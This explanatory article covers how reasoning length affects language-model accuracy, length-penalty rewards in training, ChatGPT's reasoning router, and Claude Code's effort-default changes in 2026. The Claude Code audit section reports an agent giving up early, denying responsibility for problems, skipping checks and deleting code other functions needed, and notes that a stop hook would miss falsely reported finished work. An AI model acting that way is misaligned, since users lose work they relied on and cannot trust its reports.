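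The largest drop, in the natural tests with five distractions, is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest. But a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a question, so the length could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such drop in the controlled tests. The results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce accuracy, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and accuracy still fell.

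Another task, in which models had to predict students' grades from their habits, gives some idea of how this happens. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study time and more on plausible but less useful factors, such as sleep and stress. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included a few example students with their actual grades.

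Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. On several standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The tested models are also now more than a year old.

A model can also underthink, or abandon a promising line of reasoning too early. Its answer can still be long if it spends a lot of effort overall but shows little persistence with any one idea. In logic puzzles from the same study, the shortest answers usually involved working through the clues systematically, while the longest often involved trying every possible arrangement and second-guessing earlier deductions.

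Answers can also be too short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which, for a given model and question, both very short and very long answers were less likely to be correct. A developer that wants shorter reasoning therefore has to remove unnecessary steps while keeping the checks that catch mistakes, but a penalty on length discourages both.

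### A reward for shorter answers

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives its length reward in full. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's length determines a number λ:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

A correct answer receives λ as its length reward. A wrong answer receives λ if it is negative and zero otherwise. If the shortest answer in the group has 1,000 tokens and the longest has 5,000, the rewards are:

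| Length of answer | Length reward if correct | Length reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Moonshot multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the main reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the weight were 1, for example, the longest correct answer would score 0.5 in total, still more than any wrong answer. A short wrong answer gets no bonus, so the model gets no reward for brevity alone.

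The length reward can also weaken the push towards successful attempts on hard problems. Suppose the model tries a problem three times, and only the 5,000-token attempt succeeds. With a weight of 1, the attempts score 0, 0 and 0.5, instead of the 0, 0 and 1 they would score without the length reward. This halves the successful attempt's lead, and because Moonshot's method does not divide by the standard deviation, training pushes the model half as strongly towards that attempt.

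If all three attempts fail, the main reward treats them equally and the model learns nothing from it. The length reward still gives −0.5 to the longest attempt and 0 to the other two, so the model learns to use fewer tokens when it fails. That saves computation on problems it could never solve. It may also teach the model to give up too soon on problems it could have solved with more work. A similar reward could contribute to coding agents leaving work unfinished.

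The formula also doesn't account for how many tokens the model saves. Three correct answers of 1,000, 1,025 and 1,100 tokens would receive the same length rewards as those in the table, although the longest is only 100 tokens longer than the shortest. Training therefore continues to favor shorter answers even when there is little left to cut.

Moonshot first trained the model without a length penalty and then added one at a constant strength, because preliminary experiments suggested that the penalty could slow down the early phase of training.

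### Training a model to reason for a requested length

A developer can also leave the choice of length to whoever uses the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward was

*r* = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

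If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length scores 1. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.7, and a correct answer of 500 tokens scores 0.85, since the reward also penalises answers that are too short. A wrong answer of the right length scores 0. A correct answer scores below 0 only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version that treats the request as a maximum. A wrong answer always scores 0, and a correct one scores

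0.5 + α × (requested length − actual length), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If α is again 0.0003 and the maximum is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. This version encourages the model to finish early when it can, but a correct answer slightly over the limit still scores higher than a wrong one within it.

On mathematics, the first version's average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but answers that were too long partly cancelled out those that were too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was about 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. On subjects outside its training, the average length was off by 20–40%.

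Training with length targets reduced accuracy only slightly. The first version scored about 1% below a comparable model trained without them, mostly because of the AIME, where the hardest problems can take very long reasoning. The second version matched that model.

At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20–25 percentage points higher than a method that controls length only when the model is run, by cutting the reasoning off or inserting the word "Wait" to extend it. A model that has learned to plan for a budget can reach a conclusion in time rather than risk being cut off in the middle of a step. Aggarwal and Welleck used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and short budgets, so the gap might be different for a large commercial model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

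OpenAI's gpt-oss models respond to an effort setting. L1 shows one way to train a model to do this, though OpenAI may have used a different reward.

### What shorter reasoning costs on hard problems

Moonshot also made a version of Kimi k1.5 that gives short answers. It scored 94.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that are fairly easy for strong models, compared with 96.2% for the long-reasoning version. The gap was about ten times as large on the harder AIME, where the short version scored 60.8% and the long one 77.5%. Moonshot used several techniques to make the short version, including merging the weights of different models, so the length penalty doesn't explain the whole gap.

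*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) trained models with length penalties of three strengths, using two reward designs. Stronger penalties shortened answers faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. At the start of training, shorter answers tended to be correct more often than longer ones, but this advantage shrank as training continued. A likely reason is that the model drops padding first and then has to drop useful steps.

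The simplest kind of length penalty can reward a wrong answer more than a long correct one. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes it as a reward of 1 − γ × length for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 0.95, but one of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, so training would steer the model away from solving any problem that takes that long. A smaller γ avoids this but does less to discourage padding in easy answers. The paper calls this conflict a "Difficulty-Penalty Mismatch" and reports that simply mixing a length penalty into the correctness reward often lowers performance.

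One solution is to penalize length less on harder problems. Developers already have a rough measure of difficulty in the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct. They could multiply the penalty by that share, so that it applies almost fully when 15 of 16 answers are correct and hardly at all when only one is. Moonshot tracks success rates and trains more often on problems where the model does badly, but its length reward does not depend on difficulty. A drawback of scaling the penalty this way is that it would be weakest on the problems the model usually gets wrong, where long and useless answers are already common.

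*LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, instead adjusts the length penalty during training, because a fixed penalty is hard to tune and doesn't adapt as the model improves. It treats length control as a constrained optimization problem, seeking the highest accuracy within a length limit. Methods of this kind typically raise the penalty while answers exceed the limit and lower it once they fall below. The developer still has to choose the limit, and in doing so decides how much accuracy on hard problems it is willing to give up.

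### The reasons developers give

The published reasons for shortening reasoning mostly concern cost. Moonshot writes that an excessively long reasoning process is "costly during training and inference", and that people often dislike overthinking. Inference is the computation a model uses when it answers. Academic researchers give similar reasons. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* refers to "substantial training and inference costs", and Li and colleagues mention "computational cost and latency". Aggarwal and Welleck write that some models waste computation on tens of thousands of tokens, while others stop too early on complex problems.

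The developer pays for training however it later charges customers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 512 answers at each training step. With a cap of 32,768 tokens per answer, one step could require up to 16.8 million tokens, and raising the cap to 65,536 doubled that to 33.6 million. Even a company that earns a margin on every token it sells has a reason to keep training answers short, since no customer pays for them directly.

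None of these papers cites revenue from longer answers as a reason for its reward. DeepSeek says it left the reasoning unconstrained because human ideas about how to reason might limit what the model could discover. Companies probably also have a commercial reason to allow long reasoning, because it raised accuracy and accurate models are easier to sell. Moonshot's report, for instance, opens by comparing its model's scores with those of OpenAI's o1. But a company that wants high scores has reason to allow long reasoning even if it gives the model away.

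This evidence comes from companies that publish their methods and from academic researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the rewards they use to train their commercial models, so outsiders don't know whether those rewards penalise length, or how strongly. They can't tell from the models' output either. If a new model uses fewer tokens than the one before, its developer may have penalised length in training, trained the model to solve problems more directly, or lowered the default effort.

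## ChatGPT's automatic switch to slower reasoning, August to December 2025

A developer can also change how much reasoning people get without retraining a model. OpenAI did this twice in late 2025. When it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August, it added a router, software that assessed each request and sent it either to a fast model, which answers almost at once, or to a reasoning model, which can take minutes. On 11 December, OpenAI removed the router for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, but kept it for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

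### What the router did

Before GPT-5, users picked a model from a list that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, 2025). GPT-5 was a set of models, some weaker and cheap to run, others stronger and expensive, though many people thought it was a single model. According to OpenAI, a router decided when to "think longer" based on the request, the conversation so far, and patterns learned from which models people chose by hand, what they preferred and how often the answers were correct. OpenAI did not mention cost in that description, but it controlled the threshold at which a request went to a reasoning model, so it could raise or lower its computing bill without changing the models.

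In a post reproduced in Willison's *GPT-5 rollout updates*, Altman wrote that the switch had failed for part of launch day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Presumably the fast model was answering questions that needed the slow one. He added that OpenAI was adjusting the threshold so that people would get the right model more often.

The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of using the router to steer costly requests towards cheaper models. OpenAI had also sharply cut the number of reasoning requests subscribers could make. It reversed course within a week. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that from 12 August users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and that Plus subscribers could send the reasoning model 3,000 messages a week.

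Overall, though, more people used the reasoning models than before. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the share of free users who used them had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). These figures don't rule out the users' suspicion, because people who used to pick a reasoning model for everything may have got less reasoning while people who had never opened the menu got it for the first time.

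Only 7% of Plus subscribers used reasoning models when they had to pick one from a list, even though they were paying for a plan that included them. The router probably doesn't explain the whole rise in use, since OpenAI changed the models, the limits and the menu within a few days, and many people must have been trying GPT-5 out of curiosity.

### Three explanations for the removal

OpenAI announced the removal in a short note with the release of GPT-5.2. It said that, "to maximize choice", free users would now get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. Fewer than 1% of free users had used reasoning models before the router, so OpenAI could expect most of the people it had been routing to those models to stop using them.

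OpenAI told WIRED, whose reporting The Decoder summarised, that according to user feedback, people on the free and Go plans preferred the standard chat experience. An unnamed source familiar with the matter gave WIRED a more commercial reason, which was that the router had reduced daily active users, a key measure of success at OpenAI, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder itself pointed to cost, since every request sent to a reasoning model is more expensive to serve.

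OpenAI is in the best position to know why it made the decision, but it published no survey or experiment to support its statement. The account of lost users comes from one anonymous source, though the size of the loss is at least plausible. If the router sent 7% of free users to a reasoning model and one in twenty of them stayed away on a given day as a result, daily use would fall by 0.35%. Outsiders would not notice a drop that small, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could measure it in an experiment.

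Nobody at OpenAI has publicly given cost as the reason. That motive is an inference from OpenAI bearing the cost of free use. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, raising the share of requests that get one from 1% to 7% raises the average cost of a request from 1.09 to 1.63 times that of a fast answer, an increase of about half. The factor of ten is only illustrative, and Altman's percentages describe users, not requests, so the real increase could have been much larger or smaller.

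The public record isn't enough to separate these explanations, because all three predict the same decision. A free user who closes the app while the model is thinking has shown a preference for speed and may also be a lost daily user, and the unfinished answer has cost OpenAI money. Keeping the router for Plus and Pro doesn't settle the matter, because those subscribers bring in more revenue to cover the computation but may also ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. OpenAI also replaced the default model on the same day, so even a published change in usage after 11 December would have reflected both changes.

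A proper test would give the router to a random half of free users and compare how often each half came back, how long they waited for answers and how much those answers cost. OpenAI has written that it bases its default thinking times on "ongoing experiments", so it may well have tested the router in a similar way, but it has published no results. It also did not explain in its announcement why it removed the router instead of raising the threshold to send fewer requests to the slow model.

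In February 2026, two months after the removal, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on the same two plans that had lost the router. Advertising may have made losing users more costly, because a free user who comes back every day is worth more to a company that shows ads. There is no evidence that OpenAI connected the two decisions.

### The "Answer now" button and the demand for speed

By December, OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button, which cuts off the model's thinking and makes it answer immediately. The Decoder argued that the button made little sense except as a way to improve engagement figures, and that anyone who wanted a good answer should not use it.

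The button shows that OpenAI expected some people to lose patience during a slow answer, but OpenAI has not said how often people press it. Users can't make an informed choice between speed and quality, because they can see the seconds passing but not the better answer that more thinking might have produced. Aggarwal and Welleck's experiments with small models suggest that an interrupted model may do worse than one that keeps its reasoning short from the start. On a free or flat-fee plan, each press also saves OpenAI computation, so OpenAI has the same mixture of motives for offering the button as it had for removing the router.

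Other evidence suggests that people who had chosen a reasoning model also wanted faster answers. In September 2025, after some paying users complained that GPT-5 was slow, OpenAI gave them a control for how long it thinks and set the default for Plus below its previous level. OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time again in January 2026, explaining that it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and once more in February. The January change also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which users select to get more thinking, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it.

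OpenAI hasn't published the observations behind these changes, and the changes all saved it money. Still, ChatGPT users plausibly preferred speed, since many of them ask quick questions. Programmers doing longer work wanted the opposite a few months later, when Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code.

### Conversations that showed signs of distress

As a safety measure, the router also sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which OpenAI considered better suited to them. The Decoder noted that free users lost this protection along with the router. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests, so the switch was no longer necessary.

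The loss in December was probably smaller than it sounds, because the router had already been sending free users in distress to an Instant model for two months. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with help from mental health experts, training it to recognise distress and guide people towards professional help. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that Instant then performed as well as the reasoning model on these conversations, and that the router would send them to Instant instead. The claim of equal performance rests on OpenAI's own tests.

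OpenAI has to establish this again for each new fast model. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for two models it introduced to ChatGPT in August 2026, reports two kinds of self-harm test, both at the lowest reasoning setting. One checks the final reply in a fixed conversation. The other simulates a difficult user over a long conversation and checks every reply. The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy.

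| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 version | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 version | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 version | 93.2% | 91.1% |

In the long conversations, the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9% when Sol replaced the June model. OpenAI acknowledged a statistically significant regression but said it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. It built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly, so the percentages overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. The scores also cover only the lowest setting, so they don't show whether switching to deeper reasoning would have prevented some of the failures.

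### Whether training closed the gap

The October update is the clearest case of OpenAI training a fast model to do something the company had left to a slower one, though the update covered only one kind of conversation.

On 12 November, a month before free users lost the router, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 Instant, which it said used "light adaptive reasoning" on harder questions while staying fast. The fast model itself now did part of the router's job, deciding when a question needs more thought. OpenAI did not describe how it achieved this, but a model most likely has to learn such behaviour in training. If GPT-5.2 Instant kept this ability, free users still got some reasoning on harder questions after the router was removed in December.

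By August 2026, OpenAI had merged the two kinds of model for paying users, as it had hoped to do since the launch of GPT-5. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) states that Sol now produces both instant answers and those that need deeper reasoning. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model that became the default for free users that month. The announcement does not give the reasoning setting used, so some of the improvement could come from longer thinking. The Decoder noted that nobody had independently verified the figures.

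The fast models have therefore improved, and at least some of the improvement came from training. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained them so it could drop the router. It would have wanted better fast models anyway, since most people use them. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap between the fast and slow models shrank or both simply got better without results for both on the same questions over time.

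### From a router to a slider

The August 2026 update gave Plus and Pro subscribers an effort slider. According to Android Authority, its positions are Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Moving the slider between Instant and the deeper levels of GPT-5.6 Sol changes how long one model thinks, whereas the router switched between models.

Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default model, along with unlimited text chats and a "Think" button for harder questions. A screenshot in OpenAI's announcement shows the button next to a dialog titled "Get smarter answers", which offers a choice between turning on deeper reasoning and upgrading to Plus. This suggests that keeping reasoning off by default on the free plan also helps to sell paid plans, which would be another commercial reason to do it. The screenshot is from eight months after the removal, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's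 motives in December.

On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired the automatic switch from Instant to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well, except where ChatGPT switches for safety. Subscribers who want more reasoning now have to ask for it. Few people seem to do so. OpenAI tested the August models for safety at their lowest reasoning setting because that setting covers the vast majority of usage. Extending the removal to subscribers makes it harder to explain the original removal by the habits of people who don't pay, but it doesn't rule out cost, because OpenAI also bears the cost of extra reasoning under a flat subscription.

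When OpenAI removed the router from the free plan, it said it might bring the router back once the technology improved. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT, first for paying users and a day later for Free and Go users. The model can begin its answer while it is still thinking and add to it afterwards, so people can start reading before the reasoning finishes. If waiting was the main reason free users stayed away, OpenAI now has less reason to withhold automatic reasoning from them, and if it continues to do so, cost or the sale of subscriptions becomes the more likely explanation.

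## Claude Code's lower default effort, March to April 2026

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Programmers who gave the agent long, difficult jobs complained that it had become careless, and on 7 April Anthropic restored the old default. By then, a software fault was also making Claude lose its earlier reasoning. In mid-April, a new instruction briefly made its code worse. Anthropic explained all three problems in a report on 23 April.

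| Change | Dates | Intended benefit | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning removed from idle sessions, by mistake on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper return to a session | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less verbose output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

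All three came from the software around the models, not from retraining. According to Anthropic, companies that called the same models directly through its API were unaffected.

### Choosing a point on the curve

A test-time-compute curve plots the quality of a model's answers against the computation used to produce them. Anthropic says that when it calibrates a model, it picks points on this curve to serve as the effort levels (low, medium, high and so on). It then chooses one level as the default for each product, and the software sends that level to the model unless the user selects another. In March, Anthropic changed only Claude Code's default.

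Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 in early February. Before that, the software set a fixed budget of thinking tokens. With adaptive thinking, the model decides at each step whether to think and for how long, and the effort level influences that decision. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model at high effort almost always thinks, while at medium it may skip thinking on simple queries. This is risky when a small bug has a complicated cause, because the model has to judge whether a query is simple before thinking about it. Anthropic also notes that lower effort means fewer and shorter tool calls, so a coding agent may open fewer files.

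Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, users complained that the model sometimes thought for so long at high effort that Claude Code seemed frozen, and that it used a disproportionate number of tokens. Anthropic lowered the default effort partly in response. In its tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". Medium effort also avoided the occasional very long delays and made subscribers' usage limits last longer. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog in the program.

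The report gives no figures for the loss in quality, and a small average loss can include a large loss on hard tasks. Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy and the agent does equally well on them at high and medium effort, while on the other 10% it succeeds 60% of the time at high effort and 45% at medium. The average success rate falls by only 1.5 percentage points, but for someone who uses the agent only for hard tasks, it falls by 15.

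### Why most users stayed on medium

When users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic first tried to make the effort setting more visible. It added startup notices and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests deeper reasoning for a single turn. Most users still kept the medium default.

Users who kept the lower default may have been satisfied with it, ignored the notices, or assumed that the company's recommended setting was the right one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that people on the Pro plan could not change the effort level in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

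Anthropic gave more weight to the complaints than to the number of users who left the default unchanged. It restored high effort because users said they would rather start with more intelligence and turn effort down for simple tasks. According to OpenAI, free ChatGPT users had preferred speed, but programmers have to find and fix the mistakes a coding agent makes when it works too quickly.

The number of users who turned effort down after 7 April would be a useful comparison. If it was as small as the number who had turned effort up in March, then staying on a default is weak evidence of what people want, and Anthropic rather than its customers decides how much computation most sessions use.

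### What a usage limit does to the incentive

A Claude subscriber's allowance renews over five-hour and weekly windows. Lower effort makes the allowance last longer, so who benefits from a lower default depends on whether the subscriber reaches the limit.

As an invented example, suppose the allowance is 10 million tokens a week and a typical task takes 100,000 tokens at high effort and 60,000 at medium.

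| Tasks wanted per week | Tokens used at high | Tokens used at medium | Effect of the lower default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 million | 4.8 million | Anthropic saves 3.2 million tokens |
| 200 | 10 million, for 100 tasks | 10 million, for 166 tasks | The subscriber gets 66 more tasks |

Anthropic keeps all the computation saved on the lighter user, who gains only speed. The heavier user uses the saving for extra tasks, so Anthropic serves as many tokens as before. The lower default therefore helps the heaviest users get more from their limits, as Anthropic said it wanted, while the saving in computation comes from everyone else. This assumes the extra tasks are done equally well. A heavy user who had to redo a third of them at medium effort would be little better off than before.

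### A fault that erased earlier reasoning

Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a prompt cache, for a limited period so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists prices for a later model of $0.05 to read 100,000 tokens from the cache and $0.50 to process them as ordinary input.

When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the cached copy of the conversation had expired and the model had to process all of it again. On 26 March, Anthropic began removing Claude's older reasoning at that point to reduce the amount of text to process. The software should have done this once, but it removed everything except the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software removed even the reasoning behind that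 step.

Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. An agent in this state can keep trying without making progress, because it has no record of why its last attempt failed. The repeated removals also made later requests miss the cache, so a change meant to save computation ended up using more. Anthropic believes the cache misses are why some subscribers' usage limits ran out faster than expected.

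Anthropic's tests and code reviews had missed the fault. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

### A limit of 25 words between tool calls

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, produced more output tokens than its predecessor. Anthropic says this made it smarter on hard problems. To shorten the output, Anthropic used training, changes to how the product displays thinking, and a new line in Claude Code's system prompt. The line was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail.

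Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After further complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. The text between tool calls was probably useful to the model, which could refer back to its plans and findings.

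Removing the line did not undo the training meant to make Opus 4.7 less verbose. Anthropic has not described the reward it used in that training or said whether the training also reduced quality somewhat.

### Stella Laurenzo's audit

On 2 April, five days before Anthropic restored the default, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of her team's logs to GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. In the title, she called the agent "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the post drew more than 2,200 reactions within days.

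The audit covered 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Its central measure was how many files Claude read for each file it edited, which fell from 6.6 in the good period to 2.0 in the degraded period. Laurenzo described this as a move from researching first to editing first. Programmers normally check which other parts of a program call a function when they change it, and an agent that skips this check can break those parts. According to ai-suka's (2026) summary of the post, Claude edited the wrong function or deleted code that other functions needed. Claw Times, relaying The Register, adds that Claude increasingly rewrote whole files instead of making targeted edits.

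| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Uses of "simplest" per 1,000 tool calls | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| User prompts with signs of frustration | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| Times the stop script fired | 0 | 173 in 17 days |

The stop script, or "stop hook", is a small program that looks for certain phrases when Claude is about to end its turn. Laurenzo's version caught Claude giving up early, denying responsibility for a problem, or asking for permission it did not need. It would not have caught an agent that falsely reported finished work. The script fired about 10 times a day from 8 March and never before then. The lack of earlier firings is weaker evidence of a change if she wrote the script because of the trouble and never ran it over older logs. The ratio of files read to files edited is better evidence, because it depends only on actions the logs already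 recorded.

The audit has other weaknesses. It covers one team, which ran 50 or more sessions at once, and Laurenzo had Claude Opus 4.6 produce the analysis by reading its own logs. The ratio can also fall because the work changes, for instance if a team moves from repairing old code to writing new files. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent and said every senior engineer on it had similar experiences, TechRadar reported.

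### Boris Cherny's reply and the later report

Laurenzo attributed the change in behaviour to Claude thinking less deeply. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread at least part of the data. He wrote that Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning but had not reduced the reasoning itself. Someone auditing the visible transcripts could easily take the hidden reasoning to be missing.

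Cherny's reply is a fair objection to her estimates of thinking depth, but it does not explain why Claude read fewer files, since hiding text from the user does not change what the model does. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March, and Anthropic says a lower effort level means less thinking.

Anthropic's report later confirmed that users had noticed a real decline. The lower default also fits the behaviour Laurenzo had counted. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, published in July, advises users to raise the effort level if Claude skips a file, doesn't run the tests or abandons a job partway through. Her count of early stops covers 8 to 25 March, before the lost-reasoning fault began and before the length limit, so the lower default is the only one of the report's three causes that could have contributed.

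Anthropic's report does not confirm that the decline started in February. Laurenzo blamed the February updates in her title and dated the shift towards edit-first behaviour to late February and early March, but the earliest change Anthropic lists took effect on 4 March. Adaptive thinking arrived in early February and might explain an earlier drop, if the model treated too many steps as simple. Anthropic does not list it as a cause, and nobody has published a comparison that would settle the question.

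The lower default also can't explain every complaint. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to max and still found the agent sloppy and repetitive. The lost reasoning may have caused these problems, since it affected sessions at any effort level.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

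### Was Anthropic short of computing capacity?

Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose because it could not serve everyone. Nolan lists several reasons for this suspicion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had jumped from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and it had announced fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals. It had also suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo, reported by CNBC, that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing capacity, though OpenAI is a competitor with an obvious interest in the claim.

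An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand, and Anthropic repeated in its April report that it never does so intentionally. The denial may be accurate, since lowering a default does not alter the model, but the suspicion may still be partly right. Anthropic openly gave token use as one of its reasons for the change, and usage limits exist partly because computing capacity is limited and expensive. A company that lowers effort so that subscribers reach those limits less often is responding to scarcity, even if its purpose is to please them.

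Anthropic's later decisions make it less likely that a severe shortage of computing capacity was the main cause. It restored high effort after five weeks, and on 16 April it gave Opus 4.7 a higher default, xhigh. All Things How reports that xhigh uses roughly twice as many tokens as high on long runs, and that Anthropic raised subscribers' limits at the same time to compensate. A company with no spare capacity probably wouldn't have done this unless it had obtained more in the meantime. The fault that lost reasoning is also poor evidence of deliberate saving, because it made sessions more expensive to serve.

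The peak-hour limits and outages show that capacity was tight at times, but no document or insider account published so far links this to the 4 March decision. The documented reasons concern waiting time, token use and usage limits. Lower serving costs were a foreseeable result, but it is only an inference that Anthropic also wanted them.

The commercial pressure behind the reversal is clearer. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions while Anthropic was trying to attract investors for a possible stock-market listing. Before the reversal was complete, Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for Team and Enterprise customers, which would use more tokens and mean longer waits. Fortune also cited a report by The Information that Anthropic had moved its enterprise pricing towards charging by usage. Customers charged this way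 would pay for the extra tokens themselves.

### The defaults of later models

Opus 4.7's default effort level, xhigh, applied automatically to Claude Code users who had never chosen a level. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* calls it the best setting for most coding tasks. Opus 4.7 also no longer has the option of a fixed thinking budget, so users can influence its thinking only through the effort level and their instructions.

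The next models had lower default effort again. The table shows the defaults from Anthropic's *Model configuration*, as of early November 2026, and the defaults for customers who call the models directly.

| Model | Default in Claude Code | Default through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | high (medium from 4 March to 7 April) | high |
| Opus 4.7 | xhigh | high |
| Opus 4.8 | high | high |
| Opus 5 | high | high |
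| Opus 5.5 | medium | medium |
| Sonnet 5.5 | medium | high |

Opus 5.5 thus starts at the same level that caused the protest in March, but in March users got less thinking from the same model. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 at medium matches or beats Opus 5 at high on tests of coding and knowledge work, and it tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. If those tests represent a user's work, that user should lose nothing by upgrading. Anthropic also cut the token price by a fifth, from $25 to $20 per million output tokens.

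Anthropic gave users part of the improvement as speed and lower token use, though keeping the default at high would have given them all of it as better results. Its guide still recommends high for fixing a bug in an existing codebase, one of the most common tasks programmers ask for. For Opus 5.5, Claude Code also ignores effort levels saved in an older settings format, so a user who chose high before Claude Code began saving levels separately for each model starts again at medium. The reason may be technical, since the same level name means different amounts of thinking on different models.

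Sonnet 5.5 defaults to medium effort in Claude Code but to high through the API. Anthropic may be economising in the product that subscribers use, but a plainer explanation is that it also advises API customers to start at medium for well-specified coding tasks, and the API default has to cover many other uses. Opus 4.8 is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic recommends that API customers start at xhigh for coding with it, while Claude Code defaults to high.

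### From flat fees towards metered use

By November, Opus 5.5 was the default model on every Claude subscription. For Pro subscribers and users on the cheaper Team seats, the default had been Sonnet 5, a smaller model, so they moved to a stronger model at a lower effort level.

Flat fees now cover less use of the strongest models. On some plans, using the Fable models can draw on usage credits, which customers buy in addition to their subscription. Claude Code normally asks for consent before it starts using credits. If it asks during a background session and nobody answers within five minutes, it ends the turn, even if the work is unfinished. In fully automated runs, it uses the credits without asking.

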